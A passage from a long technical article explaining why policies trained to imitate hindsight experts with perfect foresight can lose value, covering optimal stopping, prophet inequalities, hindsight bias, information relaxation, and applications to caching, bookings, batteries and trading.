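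The day's low has a 20% probability of falling in the first tenth of the day, 20% in the last tenth and only 6% in the middle tenth. The same probabilities apply to the high. A low in the middle of the day is less likely because it has to be below a long stretch of prices on both sides, while a low at the open or the close has a long stretch on only one side. The eight paths already show this pattern, with counts of 3, 2, 1 and 2.

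A clone that receives the time of day will learn this U shape, and someone inspecting the clone could easily mistake it for a discovery about the market. A columnist for FXStreet (2024) admits to this kind of mistake and notes that blogs also make it when they report that stock-market highs and lows tend to come near the open and the close. Real markets may add patterns of their own. In *Information Content and Predictability of Extreme Prices in Financial Markets*, Ranaldo finds that extreme prices of currencies, stocks and bonds cluster at the beginning and end of the month, as the arcsine law would predict, but that their timing within the day is less regular.

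The low is equally likely to come before or after the high, but the two rarely come close together. The root-mean-square time between them is 0.63 of the day, based on the covariance that Mori and colleagues calculate. The expert's first trade therefore usually depends on a price several hours later.

Feller (1951), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Range of Sums of Independent Random Variables*, used Brownian motion to derive the distribution of the range. If σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the price change over one unit of time, the average range is:

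σ × √(8T/π)

The average is easier to derive than the full distribution. The height of a Brownian path's highest point above its start has the same distribution as the distance between its start and end. This distance averages σ√(2T/π). By symmetry, the low is on average equally far below the start, and adding the two averages gives the formula. *Selling a stock at the ultimate maximum* (du Toit and Peskir, 2009) also uses this fact about the distribution of the highest point.

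If volatility is 1% a day, the average daily range is 1.6%. Over 250 trading days, the expert would collect about 400% of the starting price without reinvesting, even though nobody can predict the price. It would have hardly any bad days. *The Value of the High, Low and Close in the Estimation of Brownian Motion* (2019) reports that less than 0.1% of the distribution lies below 0.7, which here means a range of 0.7%. For three moves of one unit each, the formula gives an average range of 2.76 instead of the exact 2, because a continuous path can go beyond the prices at the four observation times.

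The expert's profit therefore measures how much the price moves, not whether a policy could predict the direction. Statisticians use the range between the high and the low to measure the same thing. *Realized range-based estimation of integrated variance* (2026) describes how Parkinson's 1980 work, which built on Feller's result, led to methods for estimating volatility from highs and lows.

A clone can also be nearly certain that the low has passed and still have no advantage. Suppose the price is 1% above its running low with a quarter of the day left. With daily volatility of 1%, volatility over the remaining time is 1% × √0.25 = 0.5%, so the price would have to fall two standard deviations to reach the low again. The same fact about the highest point, applied to the lowest, gives a 95% probability that it will not. A trader who buys now and holds to the close gains about 0.05% on average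 in those cases and loses 1% on average in the other 5%, so the expected profit is zero.

### Getting close to the extreme without foresight

Although nobody can reliably sell at the day's high, some rules get closer to it than others. Graversen, Peskir and Shiryaev (1999), in *Stopping Brownian Motion without Anticipation as Close as Possible*, find the rule that minimizes the average squared distance between the selling price and the high. With time running from 0 to 1 and a volatility of 1, the rule is to sell as soon as:

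highest price so far − current price ≥ z × √(1 − t)

The constant z, about 1.12, is the only solution of 4Φ(z) − 2zφ(z) − 3 = 0, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and φ(z) is its density at z.

At a volatility of 1% a day, the seller first waits for the price to fall 1.12% from its running high. The required fall shrinks to 0.79% halfway through the day and to 0.56% with a quarter of the day left. The seller never sells at a new high before the close, because the price may well go higher. A buyer following the mirror-image rule waits for a rise of the same size from the running low.

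The smallest possible average squared distance is 2Φ(z) − 1, or about 0.74. The table compares this rule with three simpler ones, at a volatility of 1% a day.

| Selling rule | Average distance below the high | Average squared distance | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the open | 0.80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| At midday | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Rule of Graversen and colleagues | 0.80% | 0.74 | 0 |
| At the close | 0.80% | 1.00 | 0 |

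The average distance is the same in every row because the selling price averages zero change from the open under any rule, and the average high doesn't depend on the rule. The optimal rule reduces the variation in the distance, lowering its standard deviation from 0.60% for selling at the open to 0.32%. This may matter to a seller who dislikes large regrets, but it doesn't raise average profit. Most of the improvement in squared distance doesn't require watching the price, since always selling at midday already brings that figure down to 0.82.

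When a stock's price has a trend, selling close to the maximum price and making money can require different actions. Du Toit and Peskir consider a stock with average growth rate μ and volatility σ that the owner must sell by a fixed date. They compare two reasonable ways to measure how close the sale is to the maximum, both based on the ratio between the selling price and the maximum price over the whole period.

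| Aim | Sell at once | Sell after a large enough fall from the running high | Wait until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average of maximum ÷ selling price | μ ≤ 0 | 0 < μ < σ² | μ ≥ σ² |
| Largest average of selling price ÷ maximum | μ ≤ σ²/2 | never | μ > σ²/2 |
| Largest average selling price | μ < 0 | never | μ > 0 |

The last row follows from the definition of average growth and is not one of their two problems. At μ = 0, every rule gives the same average selling price. For a stock with 1% daily volatility, σ² is about 2.5% a year. If its average growth is 1% a year, an owner who wants the most money on average waits until the end. An owner using the second measure of closeness sells at once, while one using the first waits for a fall whose size depends on the time left.

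Du Toit and Peskir list several other measures, including the average time between the sale and the maximum, and note that they typically lead to different rules. *Optimal Time to Sell a Stock in Black-Scholes Model* (2008) suggests selling when the maximum is most likely to occur. For a price without a trend, the arcsine law implies that this is at both the open and the close. A clone trained to match the expert's selling minute optimizes another measure of closeness, which does not include average profit.

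Even a little actual foresight would be profitable. In *The value of foresight*, Ernst, Rogers and Zhou (2016) consider a seller who has 250 steps in which to sell a share that starts at a price of 1. The price has no trend and a volatility of 2% per step. Without foresight, every selling rule earns 1 on average. Seeing one step ahead raises the best average to about 1.054, and seeing twenty steps ahead raises it to between 1.17 and 1.19. Knowing the whole path would give about 1.28, by du Toit and Peskir's formula for the average maximum of a continuous price. Seeing twenty steps ahead, which is 8% of the period, therefore provides roughly two thirds of the gain from complete foresight.

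### What a prophet inequality guarantees

The *prophet inequality*, which Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved in the 1970s, seems to offer a way around these results. It applies to a seller who receives independent offers one at a time and knows the probability distribution of each. The seller can accept only one offer and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The theorem guarantees that there is a rule that lets the seller earn, without foresight, at least half as much on average as a prophet who knows all the offers in advance.

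*The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) shows that the seller needs only one earlier sample from each offer's distribution, without knowing the distributions themselves. The seller accepts the first offer that exceeds the highest sample.

No rule can guarantee the seller more than half of the prophet's average. Suppose the first offer is 1, and the second is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The seller gets 1 on average from either offer. The prophet takes the 100 when it is coming and otherwise takes the 1, for an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

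This guarantee does not carry over to trading profits, because a trader must first pay for the share. Correa and colleagues show this with nearly the same numbers. If the trader buys at 1 and the next price is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, the average profit is zero. The prophet buys only when the next price will be 100 and earns 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 on average. No policy without foresight can guarantee any positive fraction of the prophet's profit.

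Even for someone who already owns a share, a guarantee of half the prophet's average selling price may be very weak. If a price follows Brownian motion from 100 with a volatility of 1% a day, the prophet sells at about 100.80 on average. Half of that is 50.40, while any selling rule that doesn't use future prices averages 100.

The theorem also requires independent offers, and successive prices of a random walk are strongly dependent. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using a price that starts at 1. At each step the price is multiplied by a large number B with probability 1/B, and otherwise drops to 0 and stays there. Every selling rule averages at most 1, while with ten prices and B = 100 the prophet averages 9.91. As B grows, the best guarantee with n prices falls towards 1/n of the prophet's value.

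### When prices are partly predictable

A policy without foresight can make money if the expected next price differs from the current one. Consider a trader who can hold one share or nothing and pays no fees. The best policy holds the share whenever the expected next price is above the current price. Azar, Buchbinder and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Prophets with Initial Capital*, compare its profit with the prophet's for independent prices. On each step, the averages are:

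- best policy without foresight: average of max(0, expected next price − current price);
- prophet: average of max(0, actual next price − current price).

The same comparison works for dependent prices if the expected next price is conditional on past prices. On the coin-toss walk, the first average is 0 and the second is 0.5.

Suppose that each new price is 99, 100 or 101 with equal probability, regardless of the previous price. The expected next price is 100, so a trader gains by buying at 99 and selling at 101. The best policy earns 0.33 per step and the prophet earns 0.44. Correa and colleagues prove that when prices come independently from the same distribution, buying below the median and selling above it earns at least half of the prophet's profit. If the distributions differ, Azar and colleagues prove that a trader can still earn at least a third of it, provided that both the trader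 and the prophet start with a share. But independent draws are a poor model of stock prices, because a share that costs 99 now will probably still cost about 99 a minute later.

A modified version of the eight-path example has a more realistic kind of predictability. The first move is equally likely to be up or down, and each later move repeats the previous one with probability 0.6 in a trending market or 0.4 in a reversing market. One clone learns the labels for the low and buys when "buy" is the more common label. A second learns the labels for the high and sells short when "sell" is the more common label. Both hold their positions to the close.

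| Market | Hindsight expert | Best policy without foresight | The two clones together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The best policy follows the previous move in the trending market and bets against it in the reversing one, which earns 0.2 on each of the last two moves. The clones earn none of this profit in the trending market because they would have to buy after a rise, when the price is above its running low and the label is never "buy". In the reversing market, a first fall to 99 is the day's low in 60% of cases, so the first clone buys there and makes money. It still misses some good trades. For example, if the price goes from 100 to 101 and back to 100, another rise is likely, but the label is "wait" because the price only equals its earlier low.

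The expert's profit is a poor guide to what a policy without foresight can earn. It is lowest in the reversing market, where such a policy can earn 0.4, and higher in the coin-toss market, where such a policy can earn nothing. Ranaldo finds that the daily range is correlated with its own past values, so an expert's profits may be partly predictable from day to day even when the direction of the price is unpredictable.

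Fees also make it harder to profit. In the reversing market, the two clones together make one round trip a day, so any fee above 0.08 per order turns their profit into a loss. Azar and colleagues also prove that with a fixed cost per trade, a trader who knows only the next price, but knows it exactly, cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the prophet's profit. A profitable trade may need several small moves in the same direction to cover its costs, and the trader can't tell from the next price alone whether those moves will come.

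## Averaging the value of each action over possible futures

A clone of a hindsight expert can lose money because the labels it was trained on show which action was best but not by how much. With only two actions and one step, a programmer can fix this by weighting each label by the difference in profit between the two actions.

In the earlier example, the price rises by 1 in 90% of cases and falls by 20 in the other 10%. Before a rise, going long earns 1 and going short loses 1, so the label "long" gets a weight of 2, the difference between the two. Before a fall, the label "short" gets a weight of 40. Over 100 cases, the "long" labels have a total weight of 90 × 2 = 180 and the "short" labels 10 × 40 = 400. A policy that picks the label with the larger total correctly goes short and earns 1.1 on average. If the fall were 5 instead of 20, the "short" labels would total only 100, and the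 policy would correctly go long.

The repair works for any distribution of price changes. If D is the profit from going long minus the profit from going short, the average weight is the average of max(D, 0) for "long" and of max(−D, 0) for "short". The first average minus the second is the average of D, so the heavier label always belongs to the action with the higher average profit. The policy must pick that label every time. If it samples in proportion to the weights instead, it goes short in only 69% of cases and earns 0.42.

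Weights have no effect on an action that never gets a label, such as staying out in the earlier example with an unpredictable price and a fee of 0.25. Scoring every action on every recorded future and averaging the scores solves this problem. Going long and going short then both average −0.25, and staying out averages 0.

### Hindsight Learning step by step

Scoring is harder when the payoff of an action depends on later decisions. Accepting a cheap airline booking earns some money now, but its full value depends on whether the airline would have sold the seat for more next week. Sinclair and colleagues, whose sailing example appeared earlier, fill this gap with perfect foresight. On each recorded future, they add the immediate reward of an action to the best total attainable afterwards by someone who knows the rest of the record. The average of these sums over possible futures is the hindsight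 value:

hindsight value of a = average over futures of (reward now + best later total with foresight)

The *averaged-hindsight rule* takes the action with the highest hindsight value. It is non-anticipating because the average is over all the futures that could follow the history and doesn't depend on which one happens.

Computing this average afresh at every decision is often too slow. Sinclair and colleagues therefore train a policy to approximate the rule, using an algorithm they call Hindsight Learning:

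1. Pick at random a recorded sequence of outside events, such as a day's booking requests.
2. Run the current policy through that record in a simulator, and note every situation it reaches.
3. In each situation, score every available action by its reward plus the best total attainable over the rest of the record.
4. Add the situations and scores to the training set.
5. Update the policy on the whole set and return to step 1.

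Step 5 has two versions. In one, a network predicts the scores with squared loss, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. In the other, the network outputs action probabilities, and training raises the average score of the actions it would choose. Each situation has only one recorded future, so the network averages across similar situations in different records. As with forecasts of the next price change, squared loss pulls the predictions towards the averages.

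The method needs the same records and the same foresighted planner as hindsight imitation. Like replaying prices, it assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't influence outside events. But it keeps the scores of all the actions, whereas hindsight imitation keeps only the best action as a label for training the clone.

Scoring all the actions on the same record can also make comparisons between them less noisy. On a busy day, accepting and refusing a request may both lead to high totals, and comparing them on that day removes the luck they share. A trader choosing between long and short doesn't get this benefit, because the two profits on any price change are exact opposites. If a share has a daily volatility of 1% and an average daily gain of 0.02%, it takes 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, to bring the standard error of the average down to half of the average. Averaging still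 gives the right target here, but the data may be too noisy to estimate it accurately.

### Why waiting looks better than it is

Suppose a seller can sell an item for 101 now or wait. The next price will be 100, and the one after that will be 90 or 110 with equal probability. A seller with foresight who waits sells at 110 if that price is coming and at 100 otherwise, so the hindsight value of waiting is 105. A seller without foresight who waits can either accept 100 or gamble on a final price that averages 100, so the true action value of waiting is 100. A seller who follows the averaged-hindsight rule waits, because 105 is more than 101, and gets 1 less on average than a seller who takes the first offer.

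The rule uses no future prices. Its error comes from assuming the seller will know them from the next step onwards. The average of the best outcome in each possible future is never lower than the best average outcome, so hindsight values can be too high but never too low.

Overestimates do no harm if they are the same for every action. Sinclair and colleagues therefore define the *hindsight bias* of a situation as a difference between two overestimates. With b for the action that the rule picks and a* for the truly best action, it is:

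(hindsight value of b − action value of b) − (hindsight value of a* − action value of a*)

For the seller, this is (105 − 100) − (101 − 101) = 5. The actual loss is smaller, and a rearrangement of the terms shows why it can never be larger:

(hindsight value of b − hindsight value of a*) + (action value of a* − action value of b)

The first bracket can't be negative, because the rule picked b for its high hindsight value. The second is the true loss from that choice. In the example, they are 4 and 1. Adding up the true losses over all steps gives the *regret*, the average reward lost compared with the best policy without foresight. The rule's regret is therefore at most the sum of the hindsight biases in the situations it reaches.

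A second theorem covers the trained policy. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the algorithm chooses among M policies using N independent records of T steps. Under standard assumptions about the training, the regret is, with probability 1 − δ, at most:

2T × √(2 ln(2M/δ) / N) + the sum of the hindsight biases + a term that vanishes with more training

Quadrupling the number of records halves the first term but does not change the bias. The bound is loose, since with 100 steps, 100 records, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is 92 out of a possible 100. The theorem is more useful for showing which part of the error more data can remove.

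Sinclair and colleagues show that for some problems, such as packing items of random sizes into bins, the rule's total regret stays below a constant however long the problem lasts. They also prove that on other problems it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if a seller gets a new item every three steps, each with the prices above, the rule loses 1 on every item, and more experience doesn't reduce the loss.

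The bias is smaller for traders who can reverse their positions cheaply than for this seller. Without fees, today's position doesn't limit tomorrow's, so foresight adds the same amount to every action's score and the actions are still ranked correctly. With a fee, the later values of holding one unit and holding nothing differ by at most that fee, because the trader can always pay it to switch. This is true with or without foresight, so the bias at any step is at most twice the fee.

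Even so, a small bias can recur at every step. Suppose a trader holds one unit, pays 0.25 per order and must hold nothing after two more price moves. The next move averages −0.2, and the last is 1 up or down with equal probability. Selling now is better than holding by 0.2. But the hindsight value is 0 for selling and 0.05 for holding, because a trader who knew future prices and still had the unit would not have to pay a fee to buy it back before a rise. Under the rule, the trader therefore keeps the unit.

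### Charging for foresight

Charging the seller for the price change that follows a decision to wait removes the bias. Anyone who holds the item at 100 until the final price pays 10 if the price rises to 110 and receives 10 if it falls to 90. Waiting is then worth 110 − 10 = 100 in the first future and 90 + 10 = 100 in the second, so foresight gives no advantage and the rule correctly takes the 101. For a seller without foresight, the charge averages zero because the two futures are equally likely.

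Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, turned this idea into a general method. *Information relaxation* drops the requirement that decisions depend only on the history, and subtracts a penalty for using the extra information. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) gives the condition that makes a penalty valid: its average must be zero or less for every non-anticipating policy. For any valid penalty,

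best average reward without foresight ≤ average over futures of the largest (reward − penalty)

The proof has two steps. First, subtracting a valid penalty can't lower the average reward of a non-anticipating policy. Second, on each future, no policy can do better than a planner who knows that future and is subject to the same penalty.

There is always a penalty that turns the inequality into an equality. Let the value of a situation be the best average total reward attainable from it without foresight. At each step, the penalty is the reward plus the value of the next situation, minus the average of that sum given the history and the action. For the seller who holds on at 100, the penalty is the final price minus 100. On the coin-toss day of the previous section, it is the profit on each price move. Subtracting that profit cuts the prophetic expert's average from 2 to 0, which is the most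 a policy without foresight can earn on average.

The ideal penalty requires the values that the programmer is trying to find. Brown and Smith (2022) explain in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that, in practice, people build the penalty from approximate values. A rough penalty removes part of the bias. If the seller pays only half of the later price change, the value of waiting falls from 105 to 102.5, so the rule still waits instead of taking the 101. The rule chooses correctly only if the seller pays more than 80% of the price change.

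The method is mainly used to judge policies. Simulating a policy shows what it can earn without foresight, and the penalized planner sets a ceiling on what any such policy can earn. If the seller takes the 101, a planner with foresight and no penalty sets the ceiling at 105.5, so a better rule might earn up to 4.5 more. With the ideal penalty, the ceiling is 101, so no rule without foresight can do better. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) builds the penalty from the value of the policy being tested. Brown and Smith report that ceilings without a penalty are often weak.

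They trace the approach to earlier work on American options, which the holder can exercise at any time up to a fixed date. Like the seller, the option holder chooses between a known payoff now and an uncertain one later. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, using penalized foresight to compute upper limits on action values. Sinclair and colleagues see such penalties as a way to reduce hindsight bias, but note that someone has to design them by hand for each problem.

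### Information that seems to come free

The averaged-hindsight rule closely resembles QMDP, a method from robot planning. Under QMDP, a robot that is unsure of its surroundings computes the value of each action in every possible state, as if it could see the state from the next step onwards, and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each state. QMDP assumes that the hidden state will become known, while hindsight optimization also assumes knowledge of all future chance events. Both assume that the decision-maker will get this information without having to act to obtain it.

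In the earlier tiger example, the agent can pay 1 to find out which door hides the gold, worth 10. If it can also stand still at no cost, QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 and standing still at 0 + 10 = 10, because it assumes that the agent will know the right door after either action. The agent therefore stands still at every step and never gets the gold, although listening and then opening the right door would have earned it 9. Averaged hindsight values give the same result.

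### Airline bookings and virtual machines

Sinclair and colleagues first tested Hindsight Learning on two problems small enough to compute the best policy exactly. In the first, candidates of varying ability arrived one at a time, and the decision-maker could hire 60 of 100. In the second, an airline accepted or refused booking requests until it ran out of capacity. The table gives the average total reward over 100 arrivals.

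| Policy | Hiring | Airline bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Best without foresight | 49.9 | 39.03 |
| Averaged-hindsight rule | 49.85 | 37.27 |
| Hindsight Learning | 48.65 | 33.84 |
| Reinforcement learning (Q-learning) | 48.10 | 32.59 |
| Greedy rule | 38.76 | 31.54 |

For airline bookings, the learned policy fell short of the optimum by 5.19. Averaging over foresighted decisions accounted for 1.76 of this. The other 3.43 came from imperfect learning of the rule, which Sinclair and colleagues attribute to training that did not cover all the relevant situations. The training set contained 100 records for the airline problem and one for the hiring problem. Hindsight Learning's advantage over reinforcement learning was larger on shorter problems. With five candidates, it earned 2.17 out of a possible 2.22, while Q-learning earned 1.67, no more than hiring the first candidates to arrive.

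The third problem was to place virtual machines, which cloud customers rent, on as few physical machines as possible. Sinclair and colleagues replayed real requests from Microsoft's Azure service on 80 physical machines, in one-day runs of 288 five-minute steps. They counted how many machines each method saved compared with Best Fit, a common rule that picks the machine with the least room to spare.

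| Method | Machines saved |
|---|---|
| Upper bound with foresight | 4.96 |
| Hindsight Learning, action probabilities | 4.33 |
| Hindsight Learning, predicted scores | 3.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, three standard methods | −0.50 to −0.64 |

Hindsight Learning thus captured 87% of the largest possible saving, while standard reinforcement learning used more machines than the simple rule. The small gap to the upper bound also means that knowing the future would have added little here. This version of the test was made easier by including with each request exactly how long the customer would need the machine.

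A harder test used much larger clusters and didn't tell the policies how long each virtual machine would run. The full planning problem was too big to solve, so the hindsight scores came from a heuristic. Over 44 days on five real clusters, Hindsight Learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 machines, and three of the five improvements were statistically significant. Reinforcement learning did worse than Best Fit on four clusters. Hindsight Learning's gains over Best Fit were only 0.1% to 0.7%, but Sinclair and colleagues note that even fractions of a percent are worth millions of dollars at this scale.

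### Copying the perfect cache

Some programmers copy hindsight actions directly and still get good results. The best-known case is the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When a program requests something that isn't in a full cache, the cache must evict an item to make room. In 1966 Belady described the best choice, which is to evict the item whose next use is farthest in the future. No real cache can follow this rule, but anyone with a record of past requests can compute which items it would have evicted.

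In *An Imitation Learning Approach for Cache Replacement*, Liu, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) trained a network called Parrot to copy Belady's evictions using only past requests. A program's requests don't depend on what the cache holds, so they could compute the correct label for any state of the cache. This let them train on-policy, collecting new situations from Parrot's own behaviour every 5,000 updates. On 13 memory-intensive programs, Parrot's rate of successful lookups was more than 20% higher than that of the best existing method. On a large web-search workload, it was 61% higher than that of a common rule that evicts the least recently used item.

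This was probably because the history of requests was a good guide to later ones, not because Belady's rule requires little foresight. On one of the test programs, the rule required the next 2,600 requests to achieve 80% of its full advantage over the common rule. But Parrot's inputs identify the instruction behind each request, and programs run the same instructions again and again, while share prices contain no comparable repetition.

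Mistakes also vary less in how much harm they do in caching than in trading. If Belady's rule makes all the later decisions, a single wrong eviction causes at most one extra failed lookup, since the cache can fetch the lost item again. Some of Belady's choices make no difference, but none matters twenty times as much as another, as one did in the example with the rare fall. Counting labels is therefore much less misleading in caching. Averaging hindsight values should also work, and Sinclair and colleagues cite a proof by Mercier and Van Hentenryck that the regret of this method stays constant in several caching problems.

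Other designs predict something about the future and use a rule to choose the action. According to the overview in *CacheMind* (2026), Hawkeye learns from Belady's decisions which items are worth keeping, while Mockingjay predicts the time until each item's next use. *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (2021) describes Parrot as having one output that picks the item to evict and another that estimates the time until each item's next request.

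However, the average waiting time can be the wrong quantity to predict. Suppose a program will request item A at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise only after 1,000 steps, and will certainly request item B after 50 steps. The average wait is about 101 steps for A and 50 for B, so a cache that evicts the item with the longest average wait will evict A, which the program will probably request at the next step. The cache should instead use a prediction of the average number of failed lookups each eviction would cause, just as a trader needs the average profit of each position.

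*Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) examines where Belady's advantage comes from in caches that hold parts of large language models. It compares Belady's rule, which can skip storing a new block that the model won't need for a long time, with a version that must store every new block. In the setting closest to the largest models, ranking the stored blocks by their next use accounted for 96.6% of the advantage over the best policy without foresight. The rest came from skipping blocks, which practical caches already have ways to imitate.

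### Ordering stock

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) cites work that trains stock-ordering policies on solutions computed with full knowledge of demand. The best order in hindsight equals what customers went on to buy, so these solutions leave out the profit margin, which also affects the best order when demand isn't known in advance.

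Suppose a shop sells an item for 10, and demand will be 10 or 20 units with equal probability. Unsold units are worthless. The hindsight expert orders 10 units half the time and 20 half the time, so a policy trained to imitate it with squared loss always orders the average, 15. The table shows the average profit at two wholesale prices.

| Order | Profit at a wholesale price of 4 | Profit at a wholesale price of 8 |
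|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 60 | 20 |
| 15 units (clone) | 65 | 5 |
| 20 units | 70 | −10 |
| Hindsight expert | 90 | 30 |

At a wholesale price of 4 the shop should order 20 units, and at 8 it should order 10. The labels are the same at both prices, so the clone always orders 15. Averaging the profit of each order size over the two levels of demand gives the correct order at both prices. If the shop can keep unsold units for the next day, the clone's mistake is less serious, because an extra unit then costs only the storage.

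### Batteries and the value of stored energy

The owner of a large battery can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Storage Price Arbitrage via Opportunity Value Function Prediction*, train a network for this purpose on values computed in hindsight. They work backwards through two years of five-minute prices from New York State and compute, for each moment and charge level, how much one more unit of stored energy would have been worth to an owner with perfect foresight. They use squared loss to train the network to predict this value from earlier real-time prices and prices the market sets a day ahead.

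In operation, the controller compares the predicted worth of stored energy with the current price. Suppose it predicts that a stored megawatt-hour is worth $40. The battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging, and each megawatt-hour it delivers adds $10 of wear. Buying a megawatt-hour stores 0.9 megawatt-hours, worth $36, so the battery charges when the price is below $36. Delivering a megawatt-hour uses 1.11 stored megawatt-hours, worth $44.44. Wear brings the total to $54.44, so the battery discharges when the price is above that and does nothing when the price is between $36 and $54.44.

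In tests on 2019 prices, the method earned 64% to 88% of the perfect-foresight profit, depending on location, battery size and the cost of wear. It earned 4% to 13% more than a method that modelled prices as a random process, and 18% to 30% more than Q-learning. *Transferable Energy Storage Bidder* (2023) uses the same two-stage training.

These shares are far higher than a trader could expect from a price that moves like a coin toss. Electricity prices follow a daily pattern, and the day-ahead prices, which improved the results considerably, already show much of it. The controller also receives the current price before it acts, so it can sell at a sudden peak without predicting it. It only has to determine that the current price is higher than the stored energy is likely to be worth later. A wrong decision costs little if the battery can soon recharge.

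Copying a planner's decisions directly is riskier. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (2026) describes a network trained with squared loss to copy an optimizer's battery settings. If such settings depend on prices that the network can't predict, it will learn an average of charging and discharging, which may leave the battery nearly idle when either would have been better.

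Learning may not be necessary where the future is easy to guess. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) studied a commercial site with solar panels and electricity rates that vary by time of day. Perfect foresight reduced the annual bill by €7,734, or 24.6%. A controller that planned as if recent conditions would continue achieved nearly all of this saving. A reinforcement-learning policy trained for 500,000 steps cycled the battery unnecessarily and missed the main opportunities.

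### When to send the truck

In *Learning Algorithms for Regenerative Stopping Problems*, Jothimurugan, Andrews and colleagues (2021) found a case where how well copying worked depended on the costs. A warehouse collects orders for a city and must decide when to send a truck. Waiting lets it combine more orders into one cheaper shipment, but every waiting order adds a delay cost. They used nearly 5,000 orders from a North American company, training on two quarters of data and testing on the third. They trained on-policy, with labels from a planner that knew all the later orders.

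The clone had the lowest total cost of all the methods tested when delay was cheap, but when delay was expensive it tended to wait too long, and a reinforcement-learning method did better. This could happen because waiting costs more when it is the wrong choice than it saves when it is the right one. Suppose another order arrives within the hour in 60% of cases, and waiting saves $10, but in the rest it takes days and waiting costs $50. The most common label is "wait", even though waiting loses $14 on average. The planner's tables already contained the cost of both actions in every situation. Jothimurugan and colleagues used them only to find the cheaper action, but a programmer could train on the averaged costs instead.

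### Teachers that plan for several futures

Gawas and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher directly. In their simulated clinic, about 25 urgent and 75 routine patients call for appointments with four doctors, and a receptionist must assign or reject each caller immediately. The penalty for rejecting a patient is 200 if the patient is urgent and 50 if routine, and sending a patient to a doctor other than the preferred one incurs a tenth of that penalty. Urgent patients tend to call late, so the receptionist has to keep some appointments free.

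The *full-information expert* knows every later call. The *deterministic expert* plans for a single estimate of the future. The *scenario expert* uses the averaged-hindsight rule. It draws 5, 15 or 30 possible futures and picks the assignment with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average later cost, assuming that after the current decision it will know which future has come true. Gawas and colleagues trained a small network to copy each expert's actions, with about 400,000 labels per expert, and tested it on 1,000 new days.

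| Teacher | Cost of the clone | Cost with on-policy training | Urgent patients rejected by the first clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information expert | 2,137 | 1,957 | 15.0% |
| Deterministic expert | 1,962 | 1,943 | 11.4% |
| Scenario expert, 5 futures | 1,758 | 1,748 | 7.7% |
| Scenario expert, 15 futures | 1,695 | 1,694 | 6.1% |
| Scenario expert, 30 futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 6.0% |

The full-information expert had a cost of 1,299, much lower than the 1,647 of the scenario expert with 30 futures. But cloning the full-information expert raised the cost by 838, while cloning the scenario expert raised it by 31. A greedy receptionist who assigned every patient while there was room had a cost of 3,380, so copying the full-information expert was still far better than not planning at all.

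On-policy training reduced the full-information clone's cost by 8.5% and barely changed the others'. Gawas and colleagues explain that an expert with foresight visits only a narrow range of situations, so its clone benefits most from seeing other situations. Even with on-policy training, the full-information clone remained slightly worse than the clone of an expert that planned for a single guess at the future.

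Better experts took more computing time. Without on-policy training, the full-information expert took half an hour, while the scenario expert took 3.8 hours with five scenarios and 23.7 hours with thirty. The scenario expert also drew its futures from the same probability distributions that generated the test days, an advantage that traders lack. A trader would have to estimate those distributions from past prices or, as in Hindsight Learning, use only the one future that followed each recorded situation.

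## Trading systems that combine hindsight guidance with their own profits

The published trading systems that use hindsight experts don't rely on imitation alone. They also train the policy on the results of its own simulated trades, which, unlike the expert's labels, reflect how much each trade gains or loses. A common form of the goal is to maximize:

average profit − w × imitation loss

The weight w matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the price rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 20 with probability 0.1. If log loss measures the imitation, the best compromise at each weight is:

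| Weight w | Probability of going long | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (profit only) | 0% | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 65% | −0.33 |
| Imitation only | 90% | −0.88 |

The policy loses money at any weight above 1.375. This threshold depends on the units of profit, so weights from different papers can't be compared directly. A programmer can also reduce the weight to zero during training, so that only profit counts by the end.

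The best result in the table comes from profit alone, so imitation can only help the policy reach it, but that help can be valuable in trading. Qin and colleagues report that standard methods easily produce policies that never change position, because every trade costs a commission. Wang and colleagues trained 11 reinforcement-learning methods from scratch on their cryptocurrency data, and none reached the Sharpe ratio of holding bitcoin.

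### A value network that rejects some of the labels

The 2020 stock-index system of Liu and colleagues has two networks. One is the policy. The other, the *value network*, estimates the total reward that follows an action, given the history and assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions. The imitation loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the prophetic expert's action, but it counts only where:

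value of the expert's action > value of the policy's own action

This filter, which Liu and colleagues took from a 2018 robotics paper by Nair and colleagues, can remove labels that only foresight could justify. In the example, a position of g units earns −1.1 × g on average. An accurate value network values the expert's "long" at −1.1, the lowest of any position, so the filter always rejects that label. It accepts "short", which is valued at 1.1, unless the policy is already fully short. The accepted labels, all from the 10% of cases in which the expert goes short, pull the policy to the correct position. Without the filter, the same loss would pull it to 0.8 units long.

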